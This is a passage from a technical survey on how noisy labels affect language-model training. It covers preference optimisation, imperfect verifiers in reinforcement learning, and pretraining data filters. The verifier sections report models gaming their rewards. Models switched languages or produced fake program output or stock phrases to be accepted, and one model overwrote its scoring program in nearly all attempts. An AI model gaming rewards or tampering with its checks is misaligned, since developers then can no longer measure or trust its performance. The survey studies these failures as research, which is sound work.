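If we take the two estimates for HH-RLHF, with 39% as the assumed rate and 25% as the true one, this equals (0.36*T* − 0.14*R*)/0.22. Even on average, the negative term rewards the model for becoming ever more confident. Wang and colleagues show that UDPO tolerates an estimate that is too high, provided that one answer in each pair is always truly better. They treat the rate as a setting to tune, but tuning it still requires a trustworthy way to compare the results.

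In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) avoid the estimate by training a small network to weight each pair. They adjust this network so that the main model's preferences stay the same when software translates the prompt into Chinese and back. Their method helped most at medium and high noise rates, but they created the noise by flipping labels at random.

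Most of these methods assume that errors are unrelated to content. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong overall, but 60% are wrong on one type of question. Robust DPO divides by 1 − 2 × 0.2, which strengthens the average push from every label by two thirds. On that type of question, the average push is towards the wrong answer, so the correction increases the harm. Pan and colleagues argue that real preference errors do cluster, on complex or ambiguous prompts. Their remedy is to discard the examples whose labels fit worst with those of similar texts.

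The hardest case so far is wrong labels that match a model's mistakes and so reward answers it already tends to give. Gupta and Joshi report that in Zhu and Kang's *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the forward correction failed on such labels even when it used the true error rates. The only remedy that worked was checking the labels again.

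## Whether labelling errors are random or follow a pattern the model can learn

The argument for favouring recall depends on labelling errors cancelling out, while the argument for precision depends on models learning them. Reinforcement learning is a good setting for testing this because researchers can add false positives or false negatives to a correct verifier in any pattern they choose, then test the trained model against the correct verifier. Learnable errors can also do the most harm in this setting. A model trained on a fixed dataset can copy the labeller's mistakes, but a model in reinforcement learning generates its own training examples, so it can produce more and more of the answers that a faulty verifier wrongly accepts.

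### How random errors shrink the learning signal

Youden's index, an old measure of diagnostic tests, combines the two error rates from the previous section, the share *f* of wrong answers that a verifier accepts and the share *g* of right answers that it rejects:

*J* = 1 − *f* − *g*.

*J* is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

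As the previous section showed, random errors shrink the average gap between the rewards of right and wrong answers from 1 to *J*. Wrong answers earn *f* on average, so if a share *s* of a large group's answers are right, the group's average is *f* + *sJ*. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward, which leaves

right answers: (1 − *s*) × *J*

wrong answers: −*s* × *J*.

With a perfect verifier, these would be 1 − *s* and −*s*. Random errors therefore multiply the whole signal by *J*, and at this step false positives and false negatives have the same effect.

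Gupta and Joshi report error rates on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, for a rule-based checker and for the language-model judge that served as an example in the previous section:

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted (*f*) | Right answers rejected (*g*) | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |

If all these errors were random, the judge's signal would be a little over half as strong as the checker's, and training with it would still work, but more slowly.

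### Experiments with random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Rate or Fate?* by randomly flipping a correct checker's verdicts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 steps, five times for each pair of error rates, and tested it on 594 other problems. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems on the first attempt.

| *J* | *f* | *g* | Solved after training |
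|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Runs with a higher *J* gave better results, and the model lost almost all its ability when *J* was negative. Rad and colleagues also derive that, for any positive *J*, training should eventually reach the same accuracy as with a perfect verifier, but their runs were too short to check this.

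The two rows with a *J* of 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, so false positives did more harm than false negatives, probably because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives rare acceptances a larger boost. On a question that the model gets right 13% of the time, with groups of eight answers as in this experiment, false negatives alone leave about 33% of the clean signal and false positives alone leave about 27%. On a question that the model gets right 87% of the time, these figures are reversed. Under Rad and colleagues' formula for late training, false positives also do less harm than false negatives, because the share of wrong answers eventually falls as 1/*t*² with training time *t* if there are no false negatives, but only as 1/*t* if there are some. They cite their result as support for this formula, although the formula predicts the opposite. The extra harm from random false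 positives may therefore be limited to questions that the model usually gets wrong.

Some models tolerate much more noise than this. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped all the rewards on a random share of questions. With rewards flipped on 40% of questions, *J* is only 0.2, but Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. At 50%, where *J* is 0, it failed to learn. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although a *J* of 0.4 should only have slowed it down. *J* therefore doesn't determine how much noise a model can tolerate.

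How the errors are spread over the answers also matters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with 16 answers to each. They scored it by the average share of unit tests its programs passed. The scores below are the best for each setting, averaged over two to six runs.

| Verdicts flipped | Best score |
|---|---|
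| None | 0.900 |
| 10%, a whole group at a time | 0.891 |
| 10%, one answer at a time | 0.864 |
| 10%, one test result at a time | 0.854 |

Flipping the labels on a whole group of answers to a question exactly reverses the training signal from that question, so at a rate of 10%, nine correct signals outweigh each reversed one. Flipping single answers at the same rate puts at least one error into about 81% of groups and changes which answers rank above others. With whole-group flips, the average of two late evaluations stayed within 1 point of the clean result up to a rate of 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%, though with so few runs the true losses could be larger. Lv and colleagues also flipped whole questions, which partly explains why their flips did so little harm. A real verifier that misjudges only some answers to a question will probably do more damage at the same error rate.

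### Features that a model can learn to produce

A model can't learn to avoid or cause random errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* replaced random errors with errors that depended on a feature of the answer. Egashira and colleagues used sums of three to six decimal numbers because a program can check every answer exactly. They trained OLMo3-7B and a smaller Qwen3 model for 500 steps. With a correct verifier, both models improved from about 20% accuracy to about 90%.

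| Error in the verifier | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Flips verdicts at random | Slower, with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower, with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in English | Much slower at first, then improves |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close | Levels off early |
| Accepts any answer containing a polite opening word | Levels off early |
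| Accepts any answer that names a programming language | Collapses |

The false negatives did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid them. When the verifier rejected English, Qwen started answering in Chinese, and OLMo started writing in a way that the language detector did not recognise as English. Almost every correct answer was rejected at first, but each model learned from the few that passed how to get the rest accepted. If a verifier rejected every answer on some topic, the model could not avoid the rejections and would learn nothing about that topic.

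The false positives had the opposite effect, because the models learned to cause them. When the verifier accepted answers close to the right one, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Nearly every answer then earned the same reward, *J* was close to 0, and learning stopped.

The collapse is harder to reconcile with the analysis of random errors. A verifier that never rejects a right answer has *J* = 1 − *f*, which can't be negative, so at worst the model should stop improving. But Gupta and Joshi report final accuracy of 0.6% with the programming-language error, 64.3% with the polite word and 85.6% with a correct verifier. With the programming-language error, the model started to write program-like text followed by a made-up output, rather than just adding the language's name to its usual answer. This style earned full reward but hardly ever gave the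 right number. With the polite word, the model added the word and kept doing the arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a feature's "conditional advantage". They score each answer with the correct verifier, subtract the group's average score, divide by the group's standard deviation, and average the result over the answers that have the feature. If half of all answers are right, each right answer scores +1 and each wrong one −1. If only 3 in 10 answers with the feature are right, its conditional advantage is then (3 − 7)/10, or −0.4.

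The experiment was then repeated with many three-token phrases. Rewarding a phrase that was common at the start led to collapse if its conditional advantage was negative, and usually to a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a positive conditional advantage also tended to spread, because they appeared alongside right answers. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to die out before the model could exploit them.

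An error rate measured before training doesn't show whether the errors follow a pattern the model can learn. Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier that accepted near misses so that it accepted only those on one side of the right answer. The changed verifier made strictly fewer errors at first, but the models trained with it were worse, especially OLMo, probably because the reward now pushed them to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

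Using a correct verifier at every tenth step was enough to make the plateaus temporary, but preventing the collapse required one at every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the rewarded feature and learned to combine it with right answers. All of these verifier errors were artificial and simpler than those of a real judge.

### Models that exploit real judges

Gupta and Joshi collect cases in which models found such weaknesses on their own. In one, 94% of the outputs became the same meaningless phrase, which a language-model judge accepted as correct. In another, 5 of 10 training runs on competition mathematics collapsed, mostly within about 170 steps. In a third, the reward from a fine-tuned judge kept rising after about step 450 while true accuracy fell. Some models also had access to the program that scored them, and one small model overwrote it in 99.9% of its attempts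 and ended up solving 1.2% of the problems.

In one set of experiments, retraining a judge on the inputs that had fooled it prevented all eight collapses. A new search still found inputs that fooled the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time.

Accuracy predicts these outcomes only roughly. In one comparison, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the model worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If an 81% accurate judge made random errors, equally often on right and wrong answers, its *J* would be 0.62, and the model should have improved. Plesner and colleagues found a smaller effect with two judges that predicted whether each program would pass its tests. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge led to a best score of 0.871, compared with 0.704 for a 4-billion-parameter judge. Both accepted over 90% of the programs' correct results,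 but the smaller judge had lower precision, and the reward it gave kept rising while true performance fell. The comparison can't show that precision was the cause, because there was only one run for each judge and the judges saw different programs.

The verifier's error rates can also change as the model's answers change. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, without an answer key, accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong answers and 83% of a strong model's. That measurement comes from outside reinforcement learning, but the same problem would arise with a model that improves during training.

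### Wrong answers in the key

A correct checker still gives wrong rewards if the answer key is wrong. The harm depends on whether the model ever gives the answer in the key. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls a wrong label "inactive" if the model never produces that answer. An inactive label wastes the question, since none of the model's answers earn a reward. An "active" label matches a wrong answer that the model already gives, so training makes that answer more common.

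Zhu and Kang studied active labels in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Earlier researchers had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own wrong answers and reported accuracy within 5% of training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked those "wrong" answers and found that 16.4% were right, because some problems have several valid answers and the original check missed equivalent ways of writing them. They removed these and trained on the remaining 12,769 problems, all labelled with wrong answers.

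The model trained on wrong labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. The gap grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points on average at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. The model's average reward was 149% higher with wrong labels than with correct ones, because it was rewarded for answers it already tended to give. It also solved a narrower range of problems, scoring up to 6.1 points lower than before training when Zhu and Kang counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeded.

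On single attempts, though, the model still did better than before training. With every label wrong, the checker rejects all right answers, so *J* is negative and accuracy should have fallen. The model probably improved because it learned to present its answers properly, since a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box did as well or slightly better.

Inactive labels aren't always harmless. When Zhu and Kang replaced the answer key with random whole numbers, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting level. Few answers can have matched these numbers, but a single accidental match in a group of 16 answers gets a very large boost, so the model may have learned mostly from such matches.

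Mistakes by human annotators did similar damage. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions paired with database queries, and found errors in 62%. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports more tolerance. It replaced a share of correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer, which should be the most active label possible. With up to 30% of the labels replaced, test results in most settings stayed close to those with correct labels. Tolerance again varied by model, and Llama learned the wrong answers almost as fast as the right ones. The two studies are compatible at low rates, where Zhu and Kang's losses were also small. Together they suggest that active labels do harm gradually rather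 than causing a sudden collapse. A wrong answer key affects only its own question, whereas a feature that a judge always accepts earns a reward on every question.

### Harmful false negatives and harmless false positives

False negatives from real checkers can be very common, although the experiments with added errors make false negatives look fairly mild. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 226,000 answers to mathematics problems that a widely used rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models both marked 38.5% of them as correct, and a hand check of 200 answers from this group found one mistake. Most of the checker's errors came from wording, formatting or notation.

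False negatives did the most harm early in training, when right answers were rare. At that stage, the checker marked every answer wrong for about half of the questions, but a more careful check found that only 35% had no right answer. So for 15% of questions, the model gave right answers but learned nothing from them.

Xu and colleagues trained a small language model to recheck only the answers that the rules rejected, which added about 6% to training time. They then trained two models on 5,000 questions chosen because they tended to cause false negatives.

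| Model and checker | Average of four tests | Hard-to-check answers | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | 51.8% | 58.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with rechecking | 54.5% | 68.7% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | 57.2% | 62.7% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with rechecking | 60.0% | 69.1% | 56.9% |

Rechecking raised the overall averages by 2.6 and 2.8 points. Most of the gain came from a test that Xu and colleagues built from problems whose answers are hard to check. Qwen2.5-7B hardly improved on the three standard tests taken together. So recall mattered most for the kinds of answer the rules had been rejecting. A team that tested only on answers that are easy to check would miss this. The rechecking model presumably also accepted some wrong answers, but Xu and colleagues don't report how many.

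False positives can also be fairly harmless, as in Zhang's experiment with weak software tests. Gupta and Joshi add that the original tests accepted 15.3% of the untrained model's programs that the larger test set rejected, though only about half of those inspected were wrong. The share of such programs didn't grow over 800 training steps. The errors were systematic, but each depended on a gap in one problem's tests, so there was no single feature the model could learn and use on every problem.

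Knowing whether labelling errors are random or systematic is therefore not enough to predict how much harm they do. Systematic errors are most harmful when they reward something the model can easily produce on many questions and that usually comes with wrong answers.

### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the rewards contain no information, which makes experiments on noise hard to interpret. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, which have a *J* of 0, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

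Researchers have proposed three explanations:

- Clipping, the limit on the size of each update, isn't neutral. It may strengthen whatever the model already does most often, and Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in a code-like style that suits these problems.
- The model may have seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this problem, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
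- The gains may depend on how good the model already is at the task. Supporters of this view argue that the effect of clipping is too small to explain them, and that some models outside the Qwen family improve too. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion: random and wrong rewards failed with Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, and with both of its models on hard logic puzzles.

These explanations can all be partly true, and the studies behind them used different prompts, models and clipping, so the dispute is unresolved. It affects much of the evidence on verifiers, because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a model use one from the Qwen family. If such a model does well with a noisy verifier, it may have learned from the remaining signal or improved for reasons unrelated to the rewards.

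This doubt applies less to some results. Lv and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B failed to learn when the rewards were flipped for half the questions, so its success at 40% must have depended on the rewards. Rad and colleagues' model gained only 0.6 points at a *J* of 0. Zhu and Kang compared their models with one rewarded only for format, which separates learning the format from learning mathematics. Reports of high tolerance deserve the most doubt when they use Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 without such a comparison.

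### Precision or *J*

A team choosing a verifier has to decide which errors to reduce. According to Gupta and Joshi, the literature gives conflicting advice: one line, which they trace to Plesner and colleagues, is to put precision first, and the other, which they trace to Rad and colleagues, is to maximise *J*. The choice matters when the two measures rank verifiers differently, as in this invented example:

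| Verifier | *f* | *g* | *J* | Precision if 10% of answers are right | Precision if 50% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1% | 50% | 0.49 | 85% | 98% |
| Loose | 20% | 5% | 0.75 | 35% | 83% |

The strict verifier has higher precision, while the loose one has higher *J*. Precision also rises as the model improves, even if the verifier stays the same, so it is a poor way to compare verifiers tested on different models. If the errors are random, the loose verifier gives the stronger signal in groups of eight, on both kinds of question. If its false positives share a feature that the model can produce, training could stall or collapse, and the strict verifier would be safer. Even a 1% false-positive rate doesn't rule out these failures, because a model can learn to produce the wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

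The advice conflicts less than it first appears to. Rad and colleagues recommend measuring *J* early, but they also warn that false positives are especially dangerous. Plesner and colleagues write that their experiments establish no general preference for precision or recall. They tested 25 combinations of false-positive and false-negative rates, but applied the errors to whole groups of answers at once. One random draw decided whether all of a group's passing results became failures, and another whether all its failures became passes. If only one of these happened, every answer got the same reward and the model learned nothing from the group. If both happened, failing answers were rewarded instead of passing ones. Swapping the two rates leaves the chance of each outcome unchanged, so the experiments couldn't show which kind of error is worse, apart from minor effects of a penalty for bad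 formatting.

A better experiment would hold *J* fixed and vary the mix of false positives and false negatives by flipping verdicts on individual answers. It would be run once with random errors and once with errors tied to a feature that the model can learn to produce or avoid. If *J* is the right predictor of training results, all verifiers with the same *J* should train equally good models. If precision is, verifiers with fewer false positives should train better models in both versions. The evidence so far suggests a third result, in which false positives do much more harm only when the model can learn to cause them. Rad and colleagues ran part of the random version on one model, and Egashira and colleagues tested learnable errors without matching *J*. The full experiment would need models from several families, both easy and hard questions, and regular measurements of *f* and *g* on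 the model's current answers. Repeating it with one real judge at several thresholds would show whether the model trains better at the threshold with the highest precision or the highest *J*.

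## Whether larger models need less filtering

A labelling mistake in pretraining either uses training time on a bad document or discards a good one. How much each kind of mistake matters depends on the model's size and how long its developer can train it. Recent experiments suggest that the best filter becomes looser as both increase, and in one study the larger models did best with no filter.

### How a quality filter works

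Developers usually start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that includes many badly formatted or uninformative documents. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune et al., 2025) describes a common way to train a classifier to filter them. A small language model turns each document into a vector, and the classifier learns to distinguish a small set of good documents, such as well-written answers to questions, from an equal number of random documents from the crawl. Its score estimates how likely a document is to come from the good set, and the developer sets a threshold that keeps a chosen share of the crawl.

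In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) used a classifier of this kind to build DCLM-Baseline, a widely used public dataset. Simple rules first removed most of the crawl, including non-English and repetitive pages. The classifier then kept the top tenth of what remained. This left about 3.8 trillion of the original 240 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or between 1% and 2%.

Nobody can measure the precision or recall of such a filter directly, because there is no independent list of the documents that are good for training. Researchers instead compare filters by training models on the documents each one keeps.

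### Why strict filters suit short training runs

Suppose the team with the invented pool of 10,000 documents can train on only 400. With a threshold of 0.9, 380 of those 400 will be good. With a threshold of 0.5, a random 400 of the 1,800 accepted documents will include only about 200 good ones. The lower threshold has much higher recall, but this doesn't help because the model is still trained on only 400 documents.

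Now suppose the team has enough compute for 18,000 readings. The model would read each document in the strict set 45 times, each document in the loose set 10 times, or the whole pool almost twice. The best choice now depends on how much a model gains from rereading. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) reports that Muennighoff and colleagues found a model can read the same text about four times before the benefit falls noticeably below that of new text.

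Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, produced the first scaling law for this trade-off. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from quantities such as its size and the amount of training data. They studied CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions, and started from the usual form

error = *a* × *n*ᵇ + *d*,

where *n* is the number of examples seen, *a* and *d* are constants, and *b* is a negative number that measures how useful the data is. They then let the usefulness fade with repetition. By the time the model has seen an example *k* times, *b* has shrunk to

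*b* × (1/2)^(*k*/*τ*),

where *τ* is the half-life, the number of viewings that halves it. The best tenth of their data had a *b* of −0.18 when new, and the fourth-best tenth had −0.10. With a half-life of four, the best tenth would be down to −0.09 on its fifth viewing, so a new example from the fourth tenth would be more useful. In their fitted curves, the best tenth did fall below the fourth tenth after about four passes.

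The best amount of filtering depended on the length of training. A popular filter kept 10% of a pool of 128 million image–caption pairs. When training covered 128 million examples, the filter raised average accuracy by 7.5%. Beyond 450 million examples, when the model had trained on each filtered pair more than 30 times, training on the unfiltered pool gave better results. For another filter, the law predicted that keeping the top 10% was best for runs of up to 100 million examples, the top 20% for runs of up to 350 million, and the top 30% for longer runs.

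CLIP training compares every image in a batch with every caption, so a larger pool provides disproportionately more comparisons. Goyal and colleagues also note that the crossover might come much later with a larger pool. The exact figures therefore don't carry over to language models.

### Looser filters for larger language models

Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, found a similar pattern in language models, even when no training data was repeated. Their filter, BETR, ranks web documents by similarity to questions from standard benchmarks. They trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of a pool, with compute budgets of up to 6 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and used scaling laws to estimate the best share at larger budgets.

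| Training compute (operations) | Best share to keep |
|---|---|
| Below 10²¹ | 3% |
| Around 10²² | 10% |
| Beyond 10²³ | 30% |

The best percentage of the data to keep was roughly 4 × 10⁻⁵ × *C*^0.25, where *C* is the number of operations. With ten times as much compute, the best percentage is about 1.8 times as high. If extended, the curve reaches 100% near 4 × 10²⁵ operations, but Mizrahi and colleagues caution that a different curve may fit better there. The 100% refers to a pool that had already been lightly filtered and included text rewritten by a model, not to raw web text.

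These figures are for the best split between a larger model and a longer run at each budget. When Mizrahi and colleagues kept the model size fixed and trained for longer, the best share rose much more gradually, which suggests that the shift comes mainly from model size. Their explanation is that larger models can learn from noisier but more varied text.

### Training on the whole crawl

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared the best results that different datasets can give when compute is unlimited. They couldn't train on all of Common Crawl, so they took a random sample of 670 million tokens and applied five filters from the process that produces DCLM-Baseline.

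| Filter | What it keeps | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Pages that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass these three filters and similar ones | 13% | 87 million |
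| DCLM-Baseline | The best of RefinedWeb, without duplicates | 2.1% | 14 million |

They trained models with 15 million or more parameters on each dataset, for longer and longer runs, and tuned the weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that reduces overfitting. They measured the average loss on three collections of English text: general web pages, educational pages and synthetic textbook-style writing.

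With the smallest model, the unfiltered pool did worse than the four looser filters and did not appear to be catching up. With models of 330 million parameters or more, it beat all five filters after enough training, and the crossover came earlier with larger models. The pool was the worst dataset at low compute and the best at high compute. Results on three question-answering benchmarks were noisier but showed roughly the same trends. The pool's advantage at high compute is more surprising because more than 70% of it failed the English filter, while all the test text was in English.

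Mohri and colleagues added a 100-million-token version of DCLM-Baseline to address the objection that 14 million tokens is far too little for a fair test with a large model. The unfiltered pool still did better. The filter keeps 2.1% of tokens, so yielding 100 million takes about 4.8 billion tokens of crawl, in effect seven times as much text as the pool contained.

### Junk that a large model can set aside

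Mohri and colleagues tested how much bad text a model can tolerate by adding two kinds of junk to the pool. One was strings of made-up words, each three to eight random letters long. The other was extra web pages with their words shuffled.

Shuffled pages and random strings both hurt the 15-million-parameter model at every amount tested, but the gap narrowed as models grew. At 330 million parameters, after about 11 billion tokens of training, every mixture with shuffled pages beat the plain pool except the one with eight times as much junk as real text, and that one was still improving. Shuffled pages still contain information, because a page about France will probably mention Paris whatever the order of its words. Random strings contain none, and the larger models trained with them roughly matched those trained on the plain pool.

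Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can handle junk with parts of the network that don't interfere with the rest. They prove a version of this for a very simple linear model that has to learn several unrelated tasks, some of which may be junk. A model of rank *r* can represent *r* separate tasks, and training makes it learn those that reduce the loss most. Suppose two useful tasks would reduce the loss by 4 and 1, and a junk task would reduce it by 2. A model of rank 2 learns the first useful task and the junk task, but never the second useful task. A model of rank 3 learns all three, so the junk doesn't keep it from learning either useful task.

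This protection depends on the model recognising junk, and junk can still do harm where the model can't. At the first token of a document, the model can't tell whether the words that follow will be in order, and there the shuffled pages lost their advantage. The effect matters little in practice, because most uses of a language model involve more than a few words.

### False statements

False statements are harder than junk for a model to distinguish from useful text, because they can look exactly like true ones. A page of random letters teaches the model how to continue random letters, which doesn't affect its answers to questions, but a page that names Copenhagen as the capital of France teaches it a wrong answer. Mohri and colleagues expect models of any size to learn the error if they train on enough such pages.

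They model this as a vote among the training examples that resemble a question. Let *p* be the share of the vote that goes to the right answer before filtering. As with verifiers, let *f* be the share of wrong examples that the filter keeps and *g* the share of right ones that it rejects. The filter then lowers the loss on that question by

−log[*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f* / (1 − *g*)].

This is positive whenever *f* is less than 1 − *g*, that is, whenever Youden's *J* is above zero. But the gain is small if *p* is close to 1. To see how common false statements are, Mohri and colleagues searched the crawl for documents related to exam questions and had a language model judge them. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 documents supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it. If only those documents counted, *p* would be about 94%, and even a filter that removed every false statement would lower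 the loss by less than 0.07. At a *p* of 50%, the same filter would lower it by 0.69.

The check covered only four exam subjects, chosen partly because their keywords are rare and easy to search for. False claims may be far more common on topics such as health or politics. A quality classifier may not help much on those topics, because it is trained to recognise documents that resemble the good set, and a well-written falsehood can resemble them closely. Filters that remove dangerous knowledge are a separate case, because they are meant to stop a model from learning something true.

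### A projection to the full crawl

The sample of 670 million tokens is tiny compared with the 240 trillion in the full pool, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with pools of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters, this time using RefinedWeb as the only filter. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the raw pool overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten passes over 10 billion. For an 80-million-parameter model, the largest raw pool never overtook RefinedWeb. Larger raw pools therefore need both larger models and longer training to overtake filtered data.

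They extended this trend in two ways, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four passes over the data. In both cases, the crossover for the full crawl is near 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times their estimate of the largest training run so far (5 × 10²⁶). They cite a forecast that training runs will reach 10²⁹ operations by 2030, which would still be only a tenth of the crossover.

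The two methods give about the same compute but imply very different models. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so using 10³⁰ operations for four passes over 240 trillion tokens implies a model with about 170 trillion parameters. At 600 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 17 trillion parameters and make roughly 40 passes over the same data.

The extrapolation is very long. Training a 1-billion-parameter model for ten passes over 10 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a billionth of the projected figure. The projection also applies only to RefinedWeb, so it doesn't show when the raw crawl would overtake a stricter dataset such as DCLM-Baseline.

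Mohri and colleagues list other limits. They trained only dense models, in which every parameter is active for every token. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, may be less stable on messy data. They didn't test whether the advantage survives fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Their crawl predates 2023, so it contains little AI-written text. Adding synthetic text to the filtered data could also push the crossover further away.

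Duplicates are another uncertainty, because they become more common as a crawl grows. Fang and colleagues found that near-duplicates made up 33% of a version of DCLM-Baseline built from a small crawl and 83% of one built from 20 times as many crawl files. Mohri and colleagues don't expect this to change their general conclusions, but small random samples can't show how much the repetition in a full crawl matters.

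### Repeating good text instead

The best argument for strict filters is that developers can train on the filtered text more than once. Fang and colleagues trained a 12.6-billion-parameter model on 252 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline. It averaged 0.550 across 22 tasks when all the text was new, but 0.489 with ten passes over a tenth as much text. Doubling the weight decay raised the score with repeated text to 0.523. With that adjustment, ten passes over DCLM-Baseline beat one pass over RefinedWeb, which is ten times larger, across a range of compute budgets.

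This is consistent with the results of Mohri and colleagues, because the two studies trained their models differently. Fang and colleagues gave both datasets the same number of training tokens, so their model went through RefinedWeb only once. Mohri and colleagues repeated every dataset until the model stopped improving or they ran out of compute. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) distinguishes training limited by compute, which is close to Fang and colleagues' setup, from training limited by data, which is close to Mohri and colleagues'. Fang and colleagues also expect a strictly filtered dataset to give worse results than a looser one when data is much scarcer than compute.

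For most developers, compute is still a tighter limit than data. Ten passes over DCLM-Baseline would supply 38 trillion tokens, and Mizrahi and colleagues put the training sets of production models at 15 trillion or more. Better training methods could make further passes useful. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) cites work in which stronger regularisation, especially tuned weight decay, substantially delayed overfitting on repeated text.

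The effect of model size on the value of repetition is less clear. Fang and colleagues found that a larger model trained on the same number of tokens tolerated less repetition. But *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that the best number of repeats for high-quality text rises moderately with model size. If the second result holds at larger scales, strict filters could stay useful for longer than the projection implies.

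A team can also weight documents by repeating good ones more often without discarding the rest. Fang and colleagues tested this by cutting a 280-billion-token dataset with many duplicates to 138 billion tokens. Keeping up to five copies of the best documents and fewer of weaker ones scored 41.2, compared with 40.4 when the same budget went to the best documents alone. When they had trillions of tokens to choose from, using one copy of each of the best documents did just as well, at 46.1 against 46.0.

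### Quality as a term in a scaling law

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, put data quality into a standard scaling law. For a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens, their formula is

loss = *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/(*D*ᵝ*Q*ᵞ) + *E*,

where *Q* is the share of clean examples and the other letters are constants. To fit it, they damaged up to half of the examples in a web dataset by replacing half the tokens in each with random ones. They estimated *β* and *γ* at about 0.4 each. When the two exponents are equal, loss depends on the data only through *D* × *Q*, the amount of clean text.

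Under this formula, precision matters when compute is scarce and the run is too short to use all the data. *D* is then fixed, and a filter lowers the loss by raising *Q* to the filter's precision. Recall matters when data is scarce and the model reads all of it once. In that case a filter can't add clean text but can lose some, and the share it keeps is its recall.

The extra data needed to make up for lower quality depends on *γ*/*β*, whereas Subramanyam and colleagues conclude that models are robust to moderate damage because *γ* is below 1. For language modelling, halving the quality requires about twice as much data, so the damaged examples contribute almost nothing. In a second experiment, on translation, *γ*/*β* was about 0.7 and halving the quality required only 1.6 times as much data.

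The formula has separate terms for quality and model size, which implies that a given drop in quality raises loss by the same amount in large and small models. In the junk experiments by Mohri and colleagues, however, the harm shrank as models grew. Subramanyam and colleagues used just one model size for each task, so their data can't show whether the effect of quality depends on model size.

### What quality classifiers select

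Strict filters might also do well for reasons that have little to do with text quality. A classifier's score depends on how common a kind of document is in the good set divided by how common it is in the crawl. Suppose news reports make up 10% of both, while step-by-step explanations make up 2% of the good set and 0.1% of the crawl. The ratio is 1 for news reports and 20 for explanations, so the classifier ranks explanations far higher, although the good set contains five times as many news reports as explanations.

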